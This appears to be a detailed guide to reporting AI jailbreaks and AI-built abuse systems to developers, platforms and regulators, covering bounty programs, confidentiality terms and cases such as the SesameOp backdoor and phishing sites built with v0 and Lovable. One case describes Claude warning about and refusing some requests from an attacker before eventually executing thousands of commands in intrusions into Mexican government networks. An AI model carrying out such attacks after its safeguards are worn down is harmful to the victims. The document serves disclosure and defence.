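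On the same day, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats. This exception is useful because the reporter need not have discovered the technique. An investigator who finds such a jailbreak in a criminal's files might reasonably report it too, although Anthropic's announcement mentions only public sources.

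The cyber jailbreak program has far more open terms. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic announced it around the start of July 2026, as it was restoring access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government's suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

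In its announcement, Anthropic invited reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it named no other model and did not extend the program to later versions of Claude. Someone who jailbreaks a newer model should ask Anthropic whether the program covers it before relying on the right to publish.

It is also unclear which subjects count as "cyber" under the program. Anthropic does not say whether the program has the same limits as Fable 5's cyber filters, which do not cover most fraud, web scraping and bot evasion. A jailbreak that only improves a romance scam is probably a poor fit. If the same technique also gets the model to write spyware, the report should lead with the spyware.

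### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division expressly exclude jailbreaks and model content from their programs, which focus on traditional security problems such as theft of company data, access to other people's accounts and faulty sign-in checks.

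Piao and colleagues found that Google expects jailbreak fixes to take long-term work. Google also argues that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

The first argument makes sense for many chatbot failures, but not for abuse systems. A user who tricks a model into insulting them harms nobody else, unlike someone who exploits a flaw to expose another customer's email. The builder of a scam bot takes the model's output out of the session and uses it on other people, who may never have used a Google product. The argument about complete prevention is stronger, but it better supports promising only partial fixes than refusing reports.

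Google has no disclosure program for jailbreaks and relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Users can also fill in a separate legal form explaining why the content was unlawful in their country, though Google warns there that it may take no action. Both tools deal with individual responses, so users cannot describe a jailbreak method through either. According to Piao and colleagues, Google also has a dedicated channel for abuse risks that arise from product features. That channel may suit someone who can show how a feature makes abuse easy, but it is less obviously meant for a report about one abuser.

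SpaceX's AI division tells people to send model issues to safety@x.ai. Meta says it objects to some AI reports because the problems "cannot consistently be reproduced".

Microsoft made the most AI-related policy changes of any vendor that Piao and colleagues tracked up to August 2025, mainly to its rewards and how it evaluates reports. It publishes definitions of common flaws in systems that use machine learning, along with a table of their severity. One definition covers inputs that reliably produce a "highly unexpected output". A scam bot's code is the output its builder wanted, so it would be hard to report under that definition.

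Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft and Meta in their most favorable group, the "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reporting, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Google's and Meta's arrangements as inadequate. The assessments differ because Piao and colleagues give companies credit for explaining their policies clearly, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave are concerned with the exclusion of jailbreaks. A company can explain clearly which AI flaws it accepts, publish examples and pay well, yet still exclude every jailbreak.

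Outside grades don't help much in choosing a reporting channel either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers, gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Meta received a D+ and SpaceX's AI division a D-.

### The rest of the industry

Many assistants reach the public through smaller companies that build products on another company's model. These smaller companies often have weaker reporting arrangements, or none. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. About 40% ran a paid bounty, and 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports without promising money. The others with a channel offered little more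 than an email address.

Companies that supply the underlying models did better. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and nearly half mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products. If someone built an abuse system with a small company's coding tool, and that company has no reporting page, it may be more practical to report to the supplier of the tool's underlying model.

The researchers also counted how often policies that mentioned a type of AI flaw accepted reports of it. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 mentions, or 27%. Harmful or insecure outputs were in scope in 10 of 22, or 45%, although one passage in the paper gives 42%. Even these low rates overstate how often the industry accepts such reports, because they leave out every company that did not address the subject. At most 3 of the 264 vendors expressly accepted jailbreak reports.

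By contrast, all 9 mentions of unauthorized access to data were in scope, as were 9 of 10 mentions of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its secrets. Prompt injection, the technique behind the agent hijackings that OpenAI pays people to report, was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions. Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that could hurt them or their customers. Scam bots usually hurt people outside both groups, and the person running the bot may be a paying customer.

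The vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. The most common were that the reporter could not show enough impact (8 mentions) and that the model was behaving as expected (7). Others were that the problem was hard to reproduce (5), posed little risk (4) or could not be patched (2). Evidence from a working abuse system easily shows enough impact, since it may include the names of victims and the sums they lost. But in a case of capability misuse, the model worked as designed, so vendors can still exclude the report as expected behavior.

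Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public reward information for AI, 20 used the same rates as for other flaws, 9 paid more than for most comparable flaws and 4 paid less. The study's data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic its cyber jailbreak program, so the situation may have improved since.

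### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

The jailbreak programs that pay the most also have the strictest secrecy rules. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without the company's express consent, according to the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote.

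The main reason for these agreements is that if a participant published a working biology jailbreak before the developer had dealt with it, somebody could use it to get help with a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this is a serious risk. They also relay Anthropic's argument that well-paid, legitimate channels are necessary because a malicious researcher might otherwise sell a jailbreak on the black market. That argument supports paying researchers, but a company could do so without requiring permanent silence.

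Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both have first-hand experience and an interest in better terms for testers. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release.

Their most practical complaint is about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A participant who submits one to OpenAI may not be free to tell Anthropic or Google, because the agreements do not clearly allow it. If the people who found the two jailbreaks that CERT/CC handled in 2025 had first submitted them under a similar agreement, they might have needed one company's permission to warn the others.

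The secrecy also makes it hard for governments and the public to learn how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond, and it may discourage good researchers from taking part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Users of the forum Hacker News made similar objections to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty and added that participants have no recourse if the company rejects their submission.

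The accusation about reputation is harder to prove. A company can have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret after a fix. A small change to an old jailbreak might get past the new defense, the technique might still work on a competitor's model, and dangerous answers about biology remain dangerous. These reasons justify withholding the prompts and the answers, but they do not justify stopping a researcher from reporting, in general terms, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took two months to block it.

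Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable deadline. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. This seems sensible, and Anthropic already allows much of it in its cyber program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic chose more open terms there because the government's suspension of Fable 5 put it under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less serious. That is plausible, but they infer the motive from the timing.

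Confidentiality terms are a reason for someone who has found a real abuse system to be careful about where they send the evidence first. Even in its public bounty, Anthropic asks reporters not to tell a third party about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, although they may report similar flaws in other organizations' services. The investigator needs to be able to warn the dating platform and speak to the police. Submitting the whole case to a bounty probably won't earn a reward, and it could create an unnecessary dispute about whether they may do so. If the files also contain a jailbreak, the investigator can report that separately.

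### Where a report about someone else's scam can go

The dating-platform tool fits almost none of the programs in the table. The security bounties do not apply because the tool exposes no flaw in the developer's infrastructure. The private jailbreak bounties do not apply because it does not involve biology or other weapons. The tool may not contain a jailbreak. Even if it does, Anthropic's cyber program accepts only cyber jailbreaks and lists only Fable 5.

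OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the program most likely to accept the report, though the chance is small. If Codex had built the tool, the investigator could argue that an agent had taken a harmful action with plausible and material consequences. But the program is for weaknesses in OpenAI's products, and the investigator's most useful information is about a customer. The account-integrity category concerns OpenAI's own controls, so it does not cover the fake accounts on the dating platform.

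The ordinary reporting routes are more suitable, even though most are less prominent and none offers payment:

- OpenAI has a public form for suspected policy violations and illegal content, OpenAI's *Report Content*. Users can also report some things inside its products, such as custom versions of ChatGPT and advertisements. For websites published through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI directs them to a form.
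- Anthropic's best general address is usersafety@anthropic.com.
- Google offers the thumbs-down button and the legal form, both of which are awkward for a case that did not begin with the reporter's own chat.
- SpaceX's AI division gives safety@x.ai for model issues, which may or may not include complaints about customers.

Neither Piao and colleagues nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave identify a comparable route at Meta or Microsoft. The natural places to start are the companies' general abuse-reporting or support pages, where the person reporting should make clear that the problem is a customer's conduct and not a software vulnerability.

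Some of OpenAI's reporting tools are convenient if the evidence is already on its website. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that someone who receives a link to a ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes a form for reporting illegal content under the European Union's law on online services. OpenAI asks users to write in English if they can, because otherwise it relies on translation tools.

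These forms are better suited to reporting content than software. OpenAI asks for any available web links to the material, but the dating-platform tool is on a hacked server and its conversations are on another company's site. The investigator would have to use the space for additional information to give the account identifier, the dates of the sessions and the name of the coding assistant. It would also help to say early on that OpenAI's own records should contain the sessions, since a reviewer who looks only for a link might find nothing to act on.

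## What happens after a developer is told?

An AI developer that receives a good report about a customer can close that customer's account, sometimes within hours. It has to find the account first, which it often can't do without details from the person who discovered the abuse system. In cases from 2025 and 2026, results ranged from hundreds of phishing sites taken down in a week to a single automated reply.

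### What a developer can do, and what it needs

A developer can respond to a misuse report in six main ways. Each depends on different evidence, so someone who knows which response they want can put the relevant details first.

| Response | Most useful evidence | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Match the misuse to an account | Account name or email address, session identifiers, exact times with the time zone | Deleted records, stolen accounts, resellers |
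| Revoke an API key | Part of the key, and the name of the file that contained it | Spare keys |
| Ban the user | Evidence of what the person did with the model's output | New accounts, successful appeals |
| Search for related activity | Distinctive prompts, file names, web addresses, other account names | Activity spread across several providers |
| Retrain a classifier (a filter that sorts requests or answers) | Full prompts and answers, the model's version, the access route | Legitimate requests that look the same |
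| Warn victims or police | Names of the people or organizations affected, signs that the harm is continuing | Victims whom the developer cannot identify |

Exact times are useful even when a log contains no account name, because the developer can look for a matching request in its own records. Those records may not last long. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect hacking campaigns and weapons projects whose individual requests look harmless, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A discoverer who spends six weeks on a careful report could find the conversations gone. It is safer to send the account details and dates immediately, ask the developer to preserve its records, and send the analysis later.

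The developer may be able to identify an API key from its first and last few characters. Sending only those avoids sharing a working credential, and the discoverer can offer the full key if the developer needs it.

A match does not always identify the right person. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media organizations for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Banning the owners would have punished other victims of the attacker. In such a case, the developer needs to revoke the keys and warn their owners. A discoverer can help by mentioning any sign that a key was stolen.

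Resellers can mislead even the person who built the abuse system about which model they used. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A builder who used this service might sincerely say that Claude wrote the code, but Anthropic would find no matching session. So a failed search is weak evidence that the discoverer made a mistake.

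Access through another company's product causes a similar problem. The model's developer may see only a key that the product uses for all its customers, while the product's maker knows which customer sent the request. The report should go to both companies and include the name of the product and the time of the session.

Developers can also use one account to look for others. After banning a Chinese-speaking group that was developing attacks on security products, Anthropic added monitoring to find and ban related activity. In its case against suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, it also contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. Outsiders usually cannot see this work, so a reporter who hears nothing may not know whether the developer has acted.

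### Building an abuse system and running it

Closing an account does far more damage to a system that calls a model whenever it runs than to one that a model only helped to write. A chatbot that gets every reply from a hosted model stops working when the developer revokes its API key, until the operator installs another.

SesameOp depended on an AI company's service in a less obvious way. Microsoft's incident response team discovered it in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion that had lasted for several months. It was a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. As Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains, the attacker used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants, to pass messages:

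1. The attacker left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account.
2. The backdoor collected the command, using an API key stored in its own configuration.
3. It decrypted the command and ran it on the infected computer.
4. It encrypted the result and posted it back to OpenAI for the attacker to read.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that the attacker had probably used. The companies found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services. Microsoft published the case on November 3, 2025, and said it involved no vulnerability or misconfiguration.

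Microsoft presented no evidence that ChatGPT had built this program, though someone who saw OpenAI's name throughout it might have reported that. OpenAI could still use the key to find an account and close it. Someone who finds a key can report it without knowing exactly what the program used it for. Disabling the key cut off one line of communication but left the backdoor on the infected machines, so Microsoft also published a search query that companies can use to find programs on their networks that contact OpenAI.

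In the dating-platform example, closing the account used to build the tool would not stop it, but the company whose model writes the messages to victims can interrupt the conversations. The investigator should look for a key or web address in the tool's configuration and tell each developer what its model did.

### Phishing pages built with v0 and Lovable

Some AI products host the websites they generate, so the company can remove the finished system as well as close the account. Two security firms reported phishing on such products in the summer of 2025.

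The first was Okta, which manages sign-ins for other companies. On July 1, 2025, it reported that attackers were using v0, Vercel's tool for generating web pages from written descriptions, to copy the sign-in pages of several brands. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, 2025) describes how Okta's researchers reproduced what they had seen. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) reports that a page took as little as 30 seconds to make and that at least one copy imitated Okta's own login page. Okta told Axios that it had not previously seen criminals use generative AI to build the phishing site itself.

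Vercel restricted access to the sites that Okta had identified, and the two companies worked on ways to report others. Bordjiba and De la Hoz don't mention any banned accounts or changes to v0's safeguards. Restricting access was probably the most urgent step for people who might have typed their passwords into those pages.

In August 2025, the email security company Proofpoint reported a larger problem with the website builder Lovable. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* states that the company had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email every month since February. One campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Proofpoint's researchers also tested Lovable and built working phishing sites with one or two prompts.

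When Lovable compared Proofpoint's findings with its own, some matched a group of phishing sites its staff had already discovered, and others were new. Lovable took down one group of several hundred domains the same week.

Proofpoint also reported a public Lovable project, "ups-flow-harvester", that had been used as the template for a fake UPS site. The site collected card details and sent them to a Telegram channel. Anyone could copy the project and ask for different branding. Removing it took away a starting point for new sites, which reporting only the links to existing sites could not have done. People who find an abuse system should therefore report templates, shared instructions and code repositories along with the live system.

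Lovable told Proofpoint that in July it had introduced checks on prompts as users entered them and daily scans of published sites. But Trend Micro, another security company, found 52 fake captcha pages on Vercel's hosting service and 43 on Lovable's, and saw a renewed spike in August. Reports and takedowns did not stop the abuse, though nobody knows how many more pages there would have been without the new checks.

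### Claude and the Mexican government intrusions

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found a much more serious case while looking for publicly accessible traces of attacks. One set of files contained long conversations in which someone used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal (2026) reported on February 25 that Claude warned the attacker about malicious intent and refused some requests, but eventually executed thousands of commands. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

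Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. Claims Journal does not give the date Gambit first told either company, so it is hard to judge how quickly they acted.

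The companies' responses left two disputes open. Gambit said ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through the networks and how likely detection was, while OpenAI said its tools refused to comply with attempts that violated its policies. Both could be partly right if the attacker also asked questions that looked harmless. The other dispute is over who was breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. The bans support Gambit's claim that someone misused the accounts, but an AI developer cannot easily confirm from its own records what data left another organization's network.

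The length of the campaign is also uncertain. Claims Journal reported that it lasted about a month, starting in December 2025. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026), which covers Gambit's later technical report of April 10, reports that the attacks continued until mid-February.

Similar intrusions took place after the bans. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, traced a campaign that hit a Mexican transportation organization in April 2026 and was still active in June. It also targeted Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers ran NextChat, an open-source interface that works with several companies' models, on their own server. Unit 42 compares the campaign with Gambit's findings but does not say outright that the same people were responsible. If they were, the bans removed some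 of their accounts and perhaps delayed them. Someone who already uses several models through one interface can easily switch if they lose access to one.

### Reports that went nowhere

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety@x.ai address. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know.

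In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a lawsuit filed in California on April 9, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her and to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts. On November 13, 2025, she wrote to OpenAI's support and trust-and-safety addresses. She gave his name and email address, described the fake reports, asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered more documents. The next day, a support worker called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it, but she says she heard nothing more.

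Doe alleges that on December 31 the man used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message. If so, he still had access seven weeks after her report. Police arrested him in January. She also alleges that OpenAI had deactivated his account the previous August, after an automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. These are one side's claims, and Doe did not have direct access to his chat logs.

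After Doe sued, OpenAI said it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge has since said the account will stay blocked. Doe's original message contained the man's name and email address, so OpenAI probably could have found the account in November. If her allegations are true, the failure came later, in deciding what to do about the account.

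Anthropic acted much faster on an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The route had been open for several weeks by then.

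That was improper access to Anthropic's own models, and nobody had reported an abuse system. Anthropic could revoke a key and repair a flaw without judging a customer's behavior toward someone else. A stalking complaint takes more judgment because the person complaining could be mistaken or malicious, which is a reason to give such complaints to trained staff who can ask for more evidence. Doe had offered to provide it.

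These cases cannot show how often developers act on reports. Security companies choose which investigations to publicize, and Gambit released its findings when it announced that it had raised $61 million. Lawsuits, by contrast, overrepresent failed complaints, since a victim whose complaint worked has little reason to sue. The people reporting also had unequal access to the companies. Microsoft and Okta could work with them directly, whereas Doe wrote to a support address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to draw attention to their own findings.

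One proposal is for an independent organization to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. Those statistics would be useful but would leave out most complaints about customers. Developers could also publish how many of these complaints they receive, what share a trained reviewer reads and the median time before they restrict an account or close the case.

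### Does fear of liability encourage silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may ignore reports for legal reasons. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. It is easier to prove against a company that knew about a danger, and acknowledging a jailbreak report creates evidence that the developer knew.

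OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. It later retreated from that position, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. This is good evidence that AI companies care about liability, but much weaker evidence that liability explains an unanswered email, which could also result from a small safety team or a badly managed inbox.

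The Doe lawsuit suggests that not answering a report is a poor legal defense. Doe's lawyers cite her November 13 message as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger, and the lack of any follow-up as evidence that it did nothing. She kept a copy of the message, so OpenAI could not have avoided this argument by leaving it unanswered. The court may not accept the argument, and an order to keep an account blocked does not settle whether OpenAI is liable.

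Fear of liability could still affect how companies handle reports. Doe's lawyers also quote the support worker who called her report serious and troubling, so a cautious company might tell its staff to send only bland acknowledgements. It might also choose not to create a reporting channel, or not to investigate beyond the account named in a complaint. Each of these would reduce what the company knows or admits to knowing. Fear of liability therefore seems to explain missing channels and vague replies better than it explains ignoring a detailed report that has already arrived.

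A person can make a report harder to dismiss by stating what action they want, keeping a copy, asking for a case number, and saying when they will follow up. Threatening a lawsuit is unnecessary and might move the report from the safety team to the legal department.

### When there is no account to close

When a builder runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer cannot cut off access, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can add safeguards to the next version, but the builder can keep using the old one.

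A discoverer should check where the model ran before concluding that nobody can cut off access. People can install an interface on their own server and still send every request to a commercial provider. Unit 42 concluded that the attackers using NextChat relied on commercial models, so the companies providing those models may have had accounts to close. Bordjiba and De la Hoz found copies of v0 on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with guides to building similar tools. Vercel cannot ban someone from a copy that runs elsewhere, but if the copy calls a hosted model, the model's provider can cut off access to it. The tool's configuration files often show the address it sends requests to.

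Open-weight models also run on commercial services. A company that rents out access to such a model has customers, API keys and usually some records, even if it had no part in training the model. It can respond much as OpenAI did to SesameOp.

If the model really ran on the builder's own equipment, the targeted platform and the police can still act as they would in any other case. A hosting company can shut down a rented server, and a domain registrar can suspend the web addresses used in a scam. A code-sharing or model-sharing site can remove a tool or modified model published for abuse.

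Telling the developer of an open-weight model may still be worthwhile if the evidence reveals a weakness in the model's safeguards. The developer can test for it before the next release, and companies that host the current model may be able to add their own filters. But this will not help the people a scam bot is contacting today, so whoever finds the bot should first report it to the organizations that can interrupt the scam.

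## When should the targeted platform be told first?

The targeted platform should usually hear first when an abuse system is already reaching the platform's users, because the platform can block the system from contacting its victims. Banning the builder from an AI assistant often doesn't stop that contact.

In the dating-platform example, a victim's complaint would normally lead the platform's staff to one fake account, but the tool's source code may lead them to every account the tool created. The code shows the email addresses it generates, the pause between sign-ups, and the photographs and opening lines it reuses. Staff can search their own logs for these patterns, remove the accounts and block the tool's traffic. They can also find users who replied to a fake profile but never complained, including some who haven't paid anything yet.

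A dating platform may do more good by warning users who have been talking to a scammer than by deleting the scammer's profile. Romance scammers often persuade people to move to a private messaging app, where the platform can't interrupt the conversation. If the platform deletes the profile without telling the victim, the victim may keep talking to the scammer there.

Removing accounts also alerts the builder, so the reporter should ask the platform to save its records before it closes any accounts. The report to the AI developer can follow soon after. If the developer's model is writing the live messages, the reporter should notify both companies on the same day.

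A test result has no victims and often no targeted platform, so it goes to the AI developer. The choice is less clear for a finished tool that nobody has used yet. The platform could prepare its defenses, but only the developer can interrupt work that still depends on its model.

### When the platform is the wrong place to start

Sometimes the platform is the abuser's own business. That was true of the dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted, so a complaint to customer support would have gone to the people behind the deception. The same applies to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains that carried such images, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Someone who finds a business like this should report it to the authorities and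 to the companies that provide its hosting, payments and web address.

A platform may also be honest but slow. Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union have needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tools for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the European Commission bound Meta to its commitment to cut this to two clicks within four months. Users will also be able to pick a category such as fraud or scams instead of writing a legal explanation. If a scam is taking money and nobody at the platform has replied after one working day, it makes sense to try another route.

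Third, a report can expose the person who made it. If a colleague of the builder is one of only three people who have ever seen the code, the details alone would identify the source. European law adds a smaller risk. The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, generally requires a hosting company that removes content to give the affected user its reasons, including the notifier's identity "where strictly necessary". The colleague could ask a lawyer or a specialist organization to file the report, or start with the police. The fraud investigator is safer, because the bank can report in its own name.

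### Which channel suits a whole system

Most large platforms have several ways in, and they lead to different staff.

| Channel | What it suits | Weakness for a report about a whole system |
|---|---|---|
| User abuse form | One profile, post or message | The reviewer sees a single item and may miss the pattern |
| Security or VDP inbox | Code, logs, ways around sign-up checks | Staff may reject it because there is no software flaw |
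| Trusted flagger | Illegal content within the flagger's specialty | Only approved organizations can use it |
| Legal notice | Illegal content at known web addresses | The platform has to decide only about the items listed |

The security inbox is probably the best of these for the dating-platform tool because its readers can understand source code, though the tool may exploit no security flaw. The first line should ask them to forward the report to the fraud or trust-and-safety team. Some companies do this routinely. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* explains that staff send reports to product-abuse specialists if the problem is not a traditional vulnerability but could still harm users. The investigator can also report two or three live profiles through the ordinary form and quote the case numbers in the report to the security inbox.

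The Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritize notices from trusted flaggers, which are organizations approved by a national regulator. According to *Trusted flaggers*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, an applicant must show expertise in detecting illegal content, independence from the platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. A discoverer can't get this status in time to help with one scam, but can give the evidence to an organization that already has it.

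Finding the right trusted flagger may be hard. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a European Commission study counted 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. Their most common subjects were intellectual property, the protection of minors and online violence, especially against women. Fraud was not among the most common subjects, although YouTube and Meta accept organizations with any kind of expertise. Trusted flaggers may also be short of money, judging by the quotation used as the title of an interview study of them, *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026).

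### What a notice under the Digital Services Act can force

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act obliges hosting providers, meaning companies that store content for their users, to let anyone report illegal content electronically. It applies to services offered in the European Union, wherever the company is based. A full notice contains four elements, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, sets out:

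- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the notifier's name and email address, except for certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the notifier believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The provider must confirm receipt, make a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" decision and tell the notifier what it decided. The law sets no deadline in hours or days, but delay can expose the provider to liability. A host is normally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful provider could recognize the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

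This makes precise addresses very important. Telling the dating platform that "a scam tool is active on your site" would probably not establish knowledge of anything in particular. A list of 140 fake profiles, with an explanation of how the tool uses them to get money, might well establish knowledge of all 140. The source code is on somebody else's server, so it belongs in the explanation rather than in the list.

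If the platform refuses to act, the notifier has at least six months to complain through the platform's internal system, and qualified staff must supervise the answer. After that, the notifier can go to a certified dispute body, free or for a nominal fee. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, which is far too slow for a running scam, and their decisions don't bind either side. Small companies are generally exempt from both appeal stages, but not from Article 16.

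The article also does not require the platform to take other steps a discoverer may want, such as searching for related accounts that the notice omitted or warning the victims. It does not apply to conduct that breaks only the platform's own rules. If nobody has yet used a tool on the platform, there is no content there to report.

### The American 48-hour rule

U.S. law sets a much firmer deadline for intimate images published without consent. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule also covers realistic fakes made with AI, so it is relevant to anyone who finds a harassment tool that produces them.

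Only the person in the image, or someone that person has authorized, can make the request. Someone else who finds a folder of fake nudes and the web addresses where they appear can alert the platform, but that does not start the 48-hour limit. It may be more useful to contact the people depicted, if that can be done safely. Their request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that they did not consent, and contact details.

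The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this rule on May 19, 2026. Each violation can carry a civil penalty of $53,088 (FTC, 2026). In its guide for businesses, the FTC advises companies to give every request a tracking number and notes that the law also protects people without an account on the platform. If a platform has not acted after 48 hours, the person can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

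Enforcement has been modest so far. In May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, alleging that they gave victims no way to request removal. Running a nudify tool was not itself the alleged violation, so a company could presumably answer the complaint by adding a form and honoring requests. The FTC also said in its template letter that it had not formally determined that the recipient broke the law. No FTC lawsuit under the 48-hour rule appears to have become public by early December.

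The rule does not cover scams, written threats, stalking apps or the software that makes the images. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that mainly publish material they select themselves. The National Law Review suggests that covered platforms may include businesses other than social media, such as gaming services. The FTC is at a much earlier stage on fraud. Newsroom America reports that in September the agency asked for comments on whether to change its impersonation rule, or take other action, to address advertising practices that may help scammers.

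### Hosts, registrars, app stores and payment firms

An abuse system usually depends on several ordinary businesses besides the platform where it finds victims, and any of them may be able to interrupt it.

| Service | What it can stop | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web host | The server that runs the tool or displays a fake site | The server's network address, with times |
| Domain registrar | The web address, even if the site moves to another host | The domain name and screenshots of the abuse |
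| App store | New downloads of a harmful app | The store listing and the developer's name |
| Payment firm | Further payments, and sometimes withdrawals | Account or wallet numbers, dates and amounts |
| Code repository | Public copies of the tool, including templates | The exact addresses of the project and files |

The payment firms should hear about the dating-platform tool at about the same time as the platform, because thieves can move stolen money within hours. The investigator works for a bank and may have a direct contact at the firms that received the payments. A victim can report the payments to their own bank.

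Reporting to the host takes more care in this case, because the tool sits on a hacked server whose owner is also a victim. If the host wiped the machine on receiving a report, it would destroy the saved sessions and the list of people who paid. The investigator should make sure the owner has kept a copy, and then ask the host to isolate the server without erasing it. A registrar can cause similar damage by suspending the domain of a business whose website was hacked.

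Article 16 of the Digital Services Act probably helps with reports to web hosts, app stores and code repositories that serve the European Union, because they store their customers' content. It is much less likely to help with reports to a payment firm, and a registrar that supplies only the domain name may also fall outside it. How either company handles a report depends mainly on its own rules.

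### Programs that pay for reports of misuse

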